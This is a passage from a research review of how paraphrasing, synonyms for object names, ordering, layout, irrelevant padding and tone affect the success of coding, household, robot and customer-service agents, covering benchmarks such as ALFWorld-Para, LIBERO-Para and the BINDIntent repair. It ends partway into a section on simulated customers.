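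*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of wording on a stronger coding model. The two researchers, who work at the company PointFive, gave Claude Sonnet 5 and six large open models 24 coding tasks, adding various instructions while keeping the goal and the acceptance criteria word for word. Repeating the task text made the prompt longer but barely changed the cost of a run. Asking for several approaches before choosing one made the open models produce 2.4 to 7.4 times as much reasoning, yet success stayed about the same, at 95.2% compared with 96.5%.

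These additions require extra work, so they aren't paraphrases. The agents also solved nearly every task, and wording may cause them little trouble on tasks this easy. However, on a task with an ambiguous description, telling agents to stop as soon as a small change was sufficient led to three failures in five runs, compared with none in five without that instruction. The agents had finished without opening the repository file that contained the missing requirements.

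## Household agents and unfamiliar names for objects

The casual requests in RealSWE left every file path, function name and error message unchanged. In household tasks, researchers have also changed the names of the objects an agent must find, and success fell much further.

### A house described in text

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned 120 simulated rooms into a text game. The agent first reads a list of the furniture, such as a bed, four drawers and two side tables. It then issues commands like "go to diningtable 1" and reads what is there, such as a book, a laptop and three mugs. The agent can't see inside a drawer until it opens it. Some chores also require it to clean, heat or cool an object before putting it in its place. Tests usually allow 50 steps.

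Every object has a fixed label, and the instruction templates use those labels. An agent told to "put a book in sidetable" will eventually read the words "book" and "sidetable" in a description of the room.

Many recent ALFWorld agents are trained with reinforcement learning. They attempt a large number of chores, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. In these chores, an agent can always find everything it needs by looking for the exact words of its instruction, so training never penalises this habit.

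In the 2020 study, Shridhar and colleagues trained an agent on template instructions in the text game and then tested it on camera images of the same kinds of rooms. It completed 19% of tasks in familiar rooms and 10% in new ones. With goals written by people, which contained 66 verbs and 189 nouns absent from its training, it completed 8% and 3%. These results hinted at the problem, but the agent was weak to begin with, and the human goals changed verbs, nouns and sentence structure together, so the test couldn't show which words caused the drop.

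### A large lead nearly disappears

ALFWorld-Para, which Kim, Song and colleagues published in November 2026, can separate those causes. They ran each agent on the 226 original instructions and all their paraphrases, in rooms the trained agents had already encountered. The trained agents came from four reinforcement-learning methods (PPO, GRPO, GiGPO and StraTA), each applied to the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5. For comparison, the team tested five models that had no ALFWorld training and worked from a prompt alone.

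Every model lost between 21% and 52% of its original success rate.

| Model | Original wording | Paraphrases | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO-7B | 95.8% | 61.8% | 35.5% |
| StraTA-7B | 92.1% | 62.5% | 32.1% |
| PPO-7B | 86.0% | 49.8% | 42.1% |
| GRPO-7B | 75.8% | 50.9% | 32.8% |
| StraTA-1.5B | 91.6% | 53.2% | 41.9% |
| GiGPO-1.5B | 84.4% | 53.8% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt only | 82.1% | 60.1% | 26.8% |
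| Mistral-Small-3-24B, prompt only | 80.7% | 63.8% | 20.9% |

GiGPO-7B beat Qwen3-14B, a model twice its size, by 13.7 percentage points on the original instructions but by only 1.7 points on the paraphrases. The two models ran in different software, so the size of each lead is slightly uncertain, but each model used the same software for both wordings. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), which introduced GiGPO, reports a score of 90.8% on the standard instructions, but readers can't detect this weakness from that score.

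The rankings of some training methods also reversed. PPO-7B led GRPO-7B by 10.2 points on the original wording but trailed it by 1.1 on the paraphrases. Among the 1.5B models, StraTA led GiGPO by 7.2 points on the original wording and trailed it by 0.6 on the paraphrases. With three runs of 226 tasks, chance would rarely produce a 10-point lead, so PPO-7B had a real advantage that disappeared on the paraphrases. The gaps on the paraphrases are too small to show which method performs better on them.

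### Names do most of the damage

The table groups the paraphrases by what happens to the object names. Most paraphrases that add a word to the names or replace them with synonyms also change the action.

| Model | Original wording | Names unchanged | Word added to names | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO-7B | 95.8% | 89.2% | 86.8% | 12.1% |
| StraTA-7B | 92.1% | 89.6% | 85.5% | 15.0% |
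| PPO-7B | 86.0% | 73.5% | 67.5% | 10.6% |
| StraTA-1.5B | 91.6% | 84.4% | 71.3% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.1% | 77.5% | 72.9% | 31.7% |
| Mistral-Small-3-24B | 80.7% | 76.5% | 72.0% | 44.2% |

Replaced names occur in about a third of the paraphrases but account for roughly 85% of GiGPO-7B's total loss in success. For Mistral-Small-3-24B, which was not trained on the templates, the share is about 75%. These instructions rename two things, usually the object and its destination, and the agent has to work out both. GiGPO-7B succeeds on 12.1% of them, which would mean it gets just over one name in three right if it handled the two names equally well and independently.

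Most changes of verb or sentence structure do little harm, because a rewording such as "Set a book in the sidetable" is still a plain command with both object labels in it. Questions and hints do more harm because an agent that reads "the sidetable is currently missing a book" has to infer that it should act, but they do less harm than synonyms for the object names. For GiGPO-7B with the original object names, success ranged from 95.1% on the easiest kind of action rewording to 56.2% on the hardest, and questions and hints had the lowest rates. Both figures come from runs with a repair, described below, that hardly affects results for instructions with the original names.

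Through reinforcement learning, these agents learned a skill that works mainly with the original object names. In the same software, PPO training raised the 7B model's success rate from 24.2% to 86.0% on the original instructions, but only from 4.4% to 10.6% when synonyms replaced the names.

### Knowing the word and taking the object

Training on so few words might have made the models forget what other words mean. To check, Kim, Song and colleagues gave each model a list of all 82 ALFWorld labels and asked which one a replacement name referred to. They tested all 111 replacement names from the benchmark and asked each question in five ways. Random guessing would be correct 1.2% of the time.

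The trained 7B models answered nearly 80% correctly, about the same as before training. The names they got wrong under all five wordings were mostly unusual ones, such as "range eye" for a stove burner and "bath tissue spindle" for a toilet-paper holder. The 1.5B models got only about half right. A trained 7B agent that applied its knowledge to two names independently would get both right about 60% of the time, so gaps in vocabulary explain some failures but far from all.

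To test whether the agents failed because they never came across the object, the team looked only at steps where the target was in the agent's current observation and the agent hadn't yet picked it up. The taken rate is the share of these steps at which the agent took the object. For trained agents, it was over 90% with the original names but 20% to 56% with synonyms, depending on the agent.

For example, an agent sent to fetch a novel reaches the dining table and reads that there is a book on it. Its list of allowed actions includes taking the book, but the agent walks away to search the drawers.

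The taken rate counts steps, not whole runs, so it does not separate hesitation from outright failure. An agent that ignores the book twice and takes it on the third look scores 33%, the same as an agent that takes it at once in one run and passes it twice without taking it in another. The rate also covers only the objects the agent has to pick up. An agent that takes the book can still fail to recognise the side table as the "end table", which helps explain why success can be lower than the taken rate.

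### Objects the agent hasn't seen yet

The vocabulary test listed every label for the model, but an agent that has found a book can't tell whether a closed drawer holds a closer match for "novel". Opening every drawer to check would use many of its 50 steps.

Kim, Song and colleagues argue that this uncertainty makes synonyms hard to act on. Training probably adds to the difficulty, since an agent that always received exact labels had good reason to keep looking for an exact match. However, ALFWorld has no object labelled "novel", and an agent with enough experience of its rooms could in principle learn that.

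A simple remedy is to accept the nearest match immediately. *EfficientSkill* (2026) does this in a 656-word instruction file for a prompted model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The file lists aliases such as "glass" for a cup and tells the agent to "take the closest synonym on first sight" if no exact name is available. The model reached 93.6% on ALFWorld with this file. That figure covers the whole test and doesn't isolate renamed objects, but the rule evidently doesn't prevent a high score when a capable model decides what counts as a synonym. A program that always picks the nearest word does much worse, because it may pick "newspaper" if the agent hasn't found the book yet.

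### BINDIntent, a repair outside the agent

BINDIntent, the repair that Kim, Song and colleagues propose, is a small program that rewrites the instruction while the agent works. It doesn't retrain the agent or call a language model. Before the run, it picks out the phrases that name objects, such as "novel" and "end table" in "Could you set a novel in the end table?" For each phrase, it then repeats these steps after every observation:

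1. Add any new labels to the list of those seen so far, and count the known places the agent hasn't searched, *k*.
2. Find the label on the list that is closest in meaning to the phrase.
3. Estimate *P*, the probability that this label will still be the best match after the agent has searched the remaining places.
4. Decide at random whether to commit to the match, with a probability that rises as *P* rises.
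5. After committing, put the label into the instruction, so that the agent reads "Could you set a book in the sidetable?"

To measure closeness, the program uses word vectors, lists of numbers that represent meanings. The distance between two words is

δ(*w*₁, *w*₂) = 1 − cos(*E*(*w*₁), *E*(*w*₂)),

where *E*(*w*) is the vector for word *w*. Identical words have distance 0. The program only considers labels within a certain distance of the phrase. This limit starts at 0, so that only an exact match qualifies, and grows by 0.04 with each step. A label at distance 0.3 becomes eligible at step 8.

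To estimate *P*, the program looks at how far the eligible labels are from the phrase. It fits a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, in which the probability of a distance greater than *z* is

exp[−(*z*/η)^β].

Here η sets the scale and β the shape. The program averages over the plausible values of both to get *p*, the probability that one unseen object would be a worse match than the current best. It treats each unsearched place as one independent chance of finding something better, so

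*P* = *p*^*k*.

With *p* = 0.9 and ten places left to search, *P* is 0.35. With two places left it is 0.81, and with none it is 1. Fewer than three eligible labels are too few to fit the curve, so the program instead uses the number of labels seen divided by the sum of that number and *k*.

The random decision keeps the program's total probability of having committed equal to the highest *P* so far. If *P* has risen from 0.35 to 0.81 and the program hasn't committed, it does so with probability (0.81 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35), or about 0.71. It can't withdraw the commitment, but it switches to a closer label if one appears later.

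For the eight trained agents, BINDIntent raised success on renamed objects by 17.5 to 49.1 percentage points and success on all paraphrases by 7.0 to 20.6. The table compares it with other methods on GiGPO-7B.

| Method | Names unchanged | Word added | Names replaced | All paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 89.2% | 86.8% | 12.1% | 61.8% |
| Nearest word at once | 62.5% | 58.7% | 41.9% | 54.1% |
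| Ask the agent's own model at every step | 86.7% | 87.6% | 23.9% | 65.3% |
| BINDIntent, ignoring unsearched places | 85.5% | 81.6% | 65.4% | 77.2% |
| BINDIntent | 88.9% | 86.8% | 57.6% | 77.4% |

These results are good evidence that renaming itself caused most of the failures. The agent's model and the room stayed the same, and restoring familiar labels to the instruction recovered much of the lost success. BINDIntent adds about 0.4 milliseconds per step, compared with 57 milliseconds for querying GiGPO-7B's own model.

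Removing the calculation of *P* barely changes total success, which is 77.2% without it. The program then ignores unsearched places and commits as soon as a label comes within the distance limit. The full version does better on instructions with familiar names and worse on those with new ones. If every request either kept the original names or replaced them with synonyms, the version without *P* would do better only when synonyms made up more than about 30% of requests. In ALFWorld-Para, synonyms make up slightly more than that.

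BINDIntent also leaves much of the problem unsolved. GiGPO-7B's success rate is still about 31 percentage points lower with new names than with the original ones. The program doesn't help an agent understand questions or hints, and it doesn't change how the agent searches. It also depends heavily on the word vectors. Success on renamed objects was 35.1% instead of 57.6% with vectors from a general-purpose sentence model, which seem worse at distinguishing synonyms from merely related words. Prompted models with 14 billion parameters or more succeeded more often on renamed objects, but their success rates fell by 2.8 to 4.2 points when the names hadn't changed.

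The team repeated the experiment in ScienceWorld, a text simulation in which agents carry out tasks such as measuring a melting point. Paraphrasing lowered the scores of four trained 7B agents by 10% to 20% in relative terms. Synonyms again lowered scores the most, reducing the average from 50.9 to 29.9 out of 100. Questions and hints barely lowered scores, probably because the instructions have several sentences, and the unchanged ones still state what to do. BINDIntent, with the same settings as before, raised scores on renamed objects by 7 to 10 points but overall scores by only 2 to 3.

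### Robots with every object in view

ALFWorld-Para takes its design from *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an earlier robot benchmark by some of the same researchers. *LIBERO-Para* tests models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements of a simulated robot arm. It contains 4,092 paraphrases of ten instructions, such as "Turn on the stove" and "Put the bowl on the plate". All ten tasks start from the same scene, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction.

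| Model | Original wording | Paraphrases | Percentage-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 22.8 |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 26.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, more training tasks | 96.1% | 63.7% | 32.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.9% | 64.7% | 33.2 |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 35.7 |
| π0.5, language part frozen | 78.6% | 39.1% | 39.5 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 51.9 |

These are relative drops of 23% to 53%, almost the same as in ALFWorld-Para. The match is partly a coincidence, because 52% of the LIBERO-Para instructions replace object names, compared with 34% in ALFWorld-Para.

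Synonyms for objects were again the main problem. Success was 19.8 to 51.0 percentage points lower when instructions replaced the object names than when they kept them. The second OpenVLA-OFT version, which had trained on four times as many tasks, did no better. The original instructions always call each object by one name, and the researchers suggest that this makes the models sensitive to other names. Indirect requests also lowered success, from an average of 82.7% when the action wording was unchanged to about 48% for questions and hints.

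The bowl, plate and stove are all in plain view, so uncertainty about hidden objects can't explain why these models fail on synonyms. Training with a single name for each object is a more likely shared cause, but it can't fully explain the failures, because Qwen3-14B had no such training and its success on ALFWorld-Para still fell from 77.5% to 31.7% when synonyms replaced the object names.

To find out how the robots failed, the team compared the arm's path in each failed run with the average path of successful runs. They counted a failure as a wrong plan if its path was further from that average than any successful run's path. By this measure, 80% to 96% of failures were wrong plans, and the rest were errors made on roughly the right path. The researchers conclude that the models usually misidentified the task, but a path can also deviate from the average after the robot has chosen the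 right object.

Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026), in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, separated those two possibilities for another robot model, GR00T N1.7. Their scene has one bowl on a stove and another on a wooden cabinet, and the instruction says which to pick up. When they replaced "wooden cabinet" with synonyms such as "sideboard", the arm approached the correct bowl in 223 of 250 runs. With made-up words it did so in only 4 of 150, so the model was responding to what the synonyms meant. But while it finished the task in all 50 runs with the original words, it finished in only 67.6% of the synonym runs. In the 81 failures, the arm approached the correct bowl 54 times and never approached the wrong one.

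The general vision-language model that GR00T's language component was built from picked the correct bowl in 199 of 200 test cases. As in ALFWorld, identifying what a word refers to was not enough to complete the task. For the stove, the pooled difference between synonyms and the original word was small enough to be due to chance. The experiment covers one robot model and two tasks, so it doesn't show that most LIBERO-Para failures happened this way.

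More varied training instructions can help, at least for small robot models. In *CoTinyVLA* (2026), removing paraphrases from the training data lowered success on reworded commands by 12.3 points.

Robot models still differ widely in how well they handle paraphrases. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested several on LIBERO-Para without training them on it, and their success rates ranged from 51.2% to 82.2%. OpenPI did best on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that mostly changes what the robot sees, but ranked fourth on LIBERO-Para's reworded instructions.

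## Order, layout and harmless extra detail

Household agents failed most often when researchers replaced the names of the things the agents were looking for. Many everyday differences between requests are milder, such as giving the account number first, typing in lower case or mentioning a holiday. Researchers have tested agents on these changes much less often than on paraphrases. The largest published effects come from models answering single questions, or from changes to something other than the user's request.

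### The order of facts and conditions

A traveller might ask for "a flight to Seattle that costs under $400 and leaves after 11 AM", or give the departure time before the price. The same flights satisfy both requests. No published experiment appears to test how reordering alone affects agents. Gupta's lighter edits mixed reordering with other changes, and Rabanser and colleagues included it in their medium level of rewriting, which they didn't use for their main results.

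The best evidence from agents is indirect. When Kim and colleagues reworded RealSWE's bug reports in a casual style, they also regrouped the sentences, and average success stayed the same. The new order can't have lowered average success much unless the casual wording made up for the loss.

Results for robot models are less reassuring. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) compared two equivalent descriptions of where one object should go relative to another. Three models reached a stable placement 12.2 percentage points more often with one description than the other. When the goal was to put mustard to the right of a box, the better description succeeded in 20 of 24 runs and the worse one in two. For another goal, the description that was worse on average did better. The descriptions differed in both the order of the objects and the words for the spatial relation, so either difference could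 be responsible.

Studies of single responses disagree about how much order matters. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) shuffled lists of two to twelve constraints and found that a constraint's place in the list explained at most about 0.5% of the variance in whether the model satisfied it. That can still be a noticeable effect. If a model satisfies 80% of constraints overall, 0.5% corresponds to a gap of about eight percentage points between first and last place in a list of five. Models did slightly better on earlier constraints in lists of five, but on later ones in lists of three.

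The same paper cites an earlier finding by Zeng and colleagues that the order of constraints changed performance by up to 25%, with models generally doing best when the hardest came first. Both results could be right, because shuffling tests whether early positions are better on average, and that average advantage could be near zero even if putting the hard constraints first helps.

The largest reported effect of position comes from Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*. They tested 11 models on summarising support cases and chats, answering questions from documents, and extracting details from queries. Changing position lowered the average robustness score by 18 points, from a baseline of 94.3 for two identical prompts to 76.3. GPT-5.2 lost 2 points, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 29.

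For two reasons, the 18 points from this test don't apply to agents' success rates. The researchers mostly moved whole sections of a prompt template, such as the case details or the output instructions, and a customer typing a request doesn't control the template. Their score also measures stability rather than success, so it falls whenever an answer's content and at least one of its quality ratings both change, even if the new answer is better.

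When the order of actions is part of the task, a tester has to keep it unchanged, and agents may still get it wrong. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, agents often carried out both required actions but in the wrong order. Position also matters when two constraints conflict. In *ConInstruct* (2025), models followed a newly added constraint more often if it came later in the instruction, so moving either constraint could change the result.

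### Capitals, dates and courtesies

The Princeton study tests small edits to GAIA questions, which the team counts as changes to the agent's environment. In its example, "What is the population of Paris in 2024-01-15?" becomes "Please what is the population of paris in January 15, 2024? Thank you." The same runs also changed the format of the tools' output.

Most models still succeeded almost every time, at about the same rate as on the original questions. Because several edits were combined, a large drop would have been hard to trace to any one of them. With almost no drop, the result suggests that letter case, date formats and courtesies each made little difference to most of these agents, unless some edits helped about as much as others hurt.

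This result is surprising given that the naturalistic rewrites reduced the median agent's successes by 18% on the same benchmark. Those rewrites also use lower case and casual punctuation, so both tests seem to change only the surface of the question.

The difference may come from how much of the original sentence is kept. The edited question about Paris keeps nearly every word in its original place, while the naturalistic rewrites can reduce a sentence to fragments. The prompt to GPT-4o also suggested self-corrections such as "I mean..." and hedges such as "I think". A hedge can make a fixed condition sound uncertain, and a self-correction adds a false start that the agent must ignore. Rewriting the whole sentence also creates more chances to omit a condition or make it unclear.

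If this explanation is right, lower case and politeness do little harm, and most of the loss comes from broken sentences, hedges or flawed rewrites. Rabanser and colleagues did not test these features separately, but someone could by applying one at a time to the same questions, starting with lower case.

### Plain text, Markdown and structured files

A program could send the cancellation request as labelled fields, with "cancel subscription" under "action" and 4471 under "account", while a person might use bullets. There appears to be no agent experiment that changes only the layout of the request. The best evidence concerns the files that agents read while they work.

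*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) tested 11 models on answering questions by writing database queries. The agents first searched files that described the database. These files came in four layouts: YAML, which uses indented labels and values; Markdown, which marks headings and tables with ordinary symbols; JSON, which uses nested brackets; and a compact notation called TOON. Average accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown, and 72.3% with both JSON and TOON. These differences were not statistically significant.

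Individual models varied more. The gap between a model's best and worst layout was 1.6 to 5.4 points for five of the six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and 12.2 points for the sixth, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the five open models it was 9.8 to 20.1 points. Chance probably explains many of these gaps. The main experiment works out to about 100 answers per model and layout. At 75% accuracy, four independent sets of 100 answers would differ by about 9 points from best to worst even if layout had no effect. Llama 4 Maverick's gap, from 71% with Markdown to 51% with JSON, is much harder to explain by chance.

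Layout had a clearer effect on the amount of text the agents processed. They used 60% more tokens with Markdown than with YAML, because each search of a Markdown file returned more text. TOON files were smaller, but some models had trouble choosing search terms for the unfamiliar notation. In the worst case, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 16 searches to find something that took three in YAML. The layout of a user's request rarely causes this problem, because the agent receives the whole request at once.

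Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, tested layout in agent skills, which are closer to instructions. An agent skill is a reusable file that explains how to do a certain type of work, and the agent loads it when a task needs it. They ran 40 tasks three times each with the original skill files and with several shortened versions. They used a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, and a large one, GPT-5.5.

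| Skill file | Average length in tokens | Success, small model (95% interval) | Success, large model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.7% (15.8–38.3) | Not tested |
| Original | 4,550 | 42.5% (30.8–54.2) | 64.2% (50.8–77.5) |
| Shortened by a program | 3,566 | 44.2% (32.5–56.7) | Not tested |
| Plain-text rewrite | 2,785 | 37.5% (25.0–50.0) | Not tested |
| Structured rewrite | 2,981 | 29.2% (17.5–41.7) | 55.8% (43.3–68.3) |

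The two rewrites are the most useful comparison. A language model broke each skill into short instructions, and a script wrote out the same instructions either as running text or under headings. The structured version scored 8.3 points lower on the small model, but the interval runs from a loss of 18.3 points to a gain of 0.8, so this result doesn't establish that structure did any harm. The structured version also labelled every instruction with its kind, priority and operation, and these labels could have affected the score separately from the layout. For example, an agent might skip an instruction labelled as low priority.

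The comparison with the original files is harder to interpret because the rewrites also shortened the text. On the small model, the structured version scored 13.3 points below the original, but the difference was not significant after Xu and Wu corrected for their eight comparisons. They attribute the drop to restating the instructions, because a program that only deleted sentences did not lower success. But the program removed only 22% of the text, while the rewrites removed 34% to 39%, so the rewrites may have cut something the agents needed.

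Format has much larger effects on base models, which have completed only the first stage of training and haven't yet learned to follow instructions. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested such models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. MiMo-V2.5-Base solved 14.7% with JSON, 30.7% with Markdown, and 42.0% with Markdown and XML tags combined. The experiment changed the format of everything the model read, including its earlier actions and the tool results. Later training may teach models to cope with different layouts, but this experiment didn't test that. Few people would give their requests to a base model.

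*Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) found check marks, crosses or other pictographic symbols in 47.4% of the agent instruction files it examined. Its search found no study that isolated the effect of these symbols on whether agents complete tasks.

### Separators and output formats

Studies without agents report far larger effects of formatting. Su and colleagues, who varied the character separating worked examples, also tested smaller models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. They could make any of the three models rank first by choosing the character. A larger version of Llama was no less sensitive to the choice.

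GPT-4o's gap of 45.6 points comes mostly from one outlier. Its accuracy averaged 69.3% across the separator characters, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, but fell to 33.0% with a question mark, more than four standard deviations below the average. Someone choosing a separator at random would usually lose far less accuracy.

These figures don't transfer to agents, because people seldom put a series of worked examples in a request. The separator in that experiment marked where one example ended and the next began, whereas replacing the semicolon with a comma in "cancel my subscription; my account number is 4471" affects no such boundary. The model also had only one chance to answer. Su and colleagues did find that telling Qwen2.5 7B which separator to expect raised its accuracy by 14.2 points, a remedy that could suit prompts that do contain examples.

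In the enterprise benchmark, Bogavelli and colleagues tested format by asking for the answer in JSON or YAML and comparing it with a free-form answer. They didn't rewrite the request itself in those formats. The average robustness score was 10.3 points below the score for identical prompts. Ministral 3 8B scored 92.0 when asked for JSON and 58.0 when asked for YAML. These failures matter to a company that needs YAML files, but they don't measure the effect of reformatting a request, because asking for a different output changes the task.

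The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 40 points, doesn't come from order or layout either. The largest drop for any model across a whole category was 39 points, for Llama 3.1 8B when the source text and the requested answer were in different languages. The category closest to ordinary typing, which covers spacing, spelling, punctuation, capitals, paraphrases and tone, had the smallest average drop, 8.8 points.

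### True but unneeded detail

A customer who writes "I enjoyed the cooking shows" before asking to cancel adds a true detail that the agent doesn't need. In RealSWE, removing information about the software environment neither helped nor hurt coding agents, so they seem to ignore such details easily. Customer-service agents did worse in the most direct test of padding.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, added irrelevant context to the simulated user's messages in four kinds of service task. The airline and retail tasks come from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and the delivery and in-store tasks come from the VitaBench benchmark. The last column averages the published changes for the 16 or 17 agents listed in each setting.

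| Setting | GPT-5.2, clean and padded | o3, clean and padded | Average change, all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 79.2% and 66.7% | 77.1% and 64.6% | −15.5 points |
| In-store | 65.0% and 53.0% | 64.0% and 54.0% | −10.3 points |
| Retail | 73.2% and 64.8% | 80.0% and 72.9% | −8.3 points |
| Delivery | 51.0% and 51.0% | 39.0% and 56.0% | +3.8 points |

Padding lowered every agent's success in the first three settings. In the delivery setting, 13 of the 17 agents did better with it, and the paper doesn't explain why.

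These drops are best treated as an upper estimate of the effect of ordinary chatter. The team had a language model generate the padding and repeatedly adjusted its prompt to make a strong agent, such as o3, fail as often as possible while the task stayed solvable. Real customers don't choose their digressions to make an agent fail. Some of the padding may also have given the agent a fair reason to act differently, as a remark about moving house could. The padding could appear in any of the user's messages, not just the first. In a separate test, noise did the most damage in the middle of a run, so padding only the opening request might do less harm.

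Some of the published numbers also look unreliable. The airline success rates are consistent with 48 runs per condition, probably 12 tasks with four runs each, so GPT-5.2's drop is a difference of six runs. Each of the 16 airline agents has exactly the same success rate with no noise as with another type of noise, questions that probe the limits of the agent's knowledge. Separate runs would almost never produce identical rates for every agent. In retail, GPT-5.2's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's results match to within 0.1 points in all six conditions. The direction of the padding effect in three settings is plausible, but its size needs confirmation.

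Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models often treated noise as an important clue and built an elaborate but wrong explanation around it. This finding covers all the types of noise they studied, including contradictions and faulty tool results, so it isn't specific to padding.

Other studies add little evidence about irrelevant detail. The severe version of the Princeton environment test inserts irrelevant context, but the main results use the medium version, which doesn't. Gupta's test includes irrelevant details but doesn't isolate their effect.

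### Tone

Most people are neither polite nor rude to AI systems. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the user's tone in 250,000 conversations as blunt in 81.5%, neutral in 11.6%, polite in 5.6%, rude in 0.9% and deferential in 0.4%. "Blunt" means bare requests or short commands with nothing to soften them.

Experiments on single questions give conflicting results on which tone works best. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) found that rude prompts did better than polite ones, but it used only 50 questions and one model, ChatGPT 4o. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested three other models and found that neutral or very polite prompts tended to do slightly better than very rude ones, though most of the differences were not significant. In *Mind Your Tone* (2026), a later study with the same main title, the best tone depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst with neutral prompts,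 but the differences were small.

*Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 570 questions ten times in each tone, enough to compare the effect of tone with random variation. Accuracy averaged 88.6% with flattering prompts and 89.0% with rude ones. That 0.4-point difference was smaller than the variation between runs in the same tone, which was 1.2 points across the flattering runs and 1.8 across the rude ones. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that tone and performance have no stable relationship.

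There appears to be no controlled test of how politeness affects agents. The nearest evidence is the "please" and "thank you" in the Princeton edits, which did no visible harm to most models' performance. Those edits don't cover an angry customer, or one who apologises so much that the request is hard to find. In a conversation, tone could also affect how readily an agent grants a refund or asks another question, which a multiple-choice test can't measure.

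## Failures caused by the scaffold, the simulated user or the grader

Rewording a request can lower an agent's success rate even when the agent's model would have understood the new wording, because other components also affect the result. In a customer-service benchmark, a model playing the customer turns the instruction into chat messages. The scaffold may interpret those messages before the agent's model acts on them, and a grader checks the result. Any of these components could mishandle a rewording such as "end my plan."

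### A scaffold that picks the wrong step

One example is the rewording test in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, where an agent running on Qwen3-235B manages a 15-step purchasing project and the user asks for the steps out of order over 44 turns. A run succeeds only if the agent performs each required step exactly once and does nothing else, except for repeats that the user explicitly orders.

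Two of the four scaffolds in the study use a matcher, an extra call to the same model that decides which step each request refers to. The scaffold then looks up that step in its records and adds an instruction to the user's message, for example that the step is already done and shouldn't be repeated. The strictest scaffold also blocks actions that its records don't allow.

The researchers first used requests from their own templates, then had a different model rewrite them. The table shows the share of 64 runs that succeeded with each wording.

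| What the scaffold adds to the conversation | Template wording | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 50% |
| An accurate checklist | 62% | 61% |
| Instructions based on the matcher | 92% | 58% |
| The same instructions, plus blocking | 100% | 78% |

Chance could explain the changes in the first two rows but not the drops in the last two. The matcher correctly identified every template request and almost 98% of the rewritten ones. Nearly all its mistakes involved one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which replaced "place the main equipment order". The matcher mistook it for a neighbouring step that also involved equipment. If that step was finished, the scaffold told the agent that the work was already done, so the agent never placed the order. When the same model read the phrase in the plain conversation, it identified the right step.

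With the strictest scaffold, the matcher misidentified 29 of 1,216 requests (2.4%). Fourteen of the 64 runs failed, and in 11 of those the agent had answered a request for a missed step by naming a different step. Each run contains 19 of these requests and fails if the agent misses a single step, so a small error rate per request caused about a sixth of the runs to fail.

One phrase caused most of the 22-point drop, so the drop is weak evidence of what a typical rewording would do. The strictest scaffold's success rate barely changed between the study's own paraphrases (98% compared with 97%). On the rewritten requests, it succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain conversation. But its prompt robustness ratio is 0.78 and the plain conversation's is 1, so a buyer who chose by the ratio would pick the agent that succeeded less often.

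The researchers suggest that such a scaffold should show which step it has matched, so the user can catch the mistake. *UniACE* (2026) points out that a scaffold's prompt structure, memory, error messages and stopping rules can also change the outcome, even when the model, task and tools stay the same.

### A customer played by a model

In τ-bench, the task instruction goes to the user simulator, the model that plays the customer, and the agent sees only the messages the simulator writes. The simulator might turn a garbled instruction into clear messages, which would hide the agent's sensitivity to wording. Or it might misread the instruction and ask for the wrong thing.

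Rabanser and colleagues rewrote the instruction and also told the simulator to keep up the new style. In their example for the strong level, they tell it to be relaxed while "conveying all necessary information clearly". Without such a directive, the simulator might open with a casual message and then return to its usual polished style. But the directive may also affect what the simulator says, since a model told to be relaxed might leave out a condition or make it sound optional.

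The rewrite that turned three checked bags into three bags "with me" could cause this kind of failure. If the agent asks whether the customer wants to check the bags, a simulator working from the original instruction would say yes, but one working from the rewrite would have to guess. If it says they are carry-on bags, the agent books no checked bags and fails the database check, despite doing what the customer asked.

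A rewrite could also change when the simulated customer reveals details. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), a GPT-4o simulator tends to give details at the start that a person would give bit by bit. Most simulators in that study made agents look more successful than they were with people. A terse rewrite might make the simulator reveal less at the start, so that the agent has to ask for the rest.

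*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test by giving some simulated phone customers a personality. One was a patient office administrator, and another was a flustered retired librarian who shares information only when asked. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. With no personality specified, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse, so a plain simulator prompt isn't necessarily easier for agents. The researchers assigned personalities to tasks at random, but each task had only one, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap.

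### How often simulated customers make mistakes

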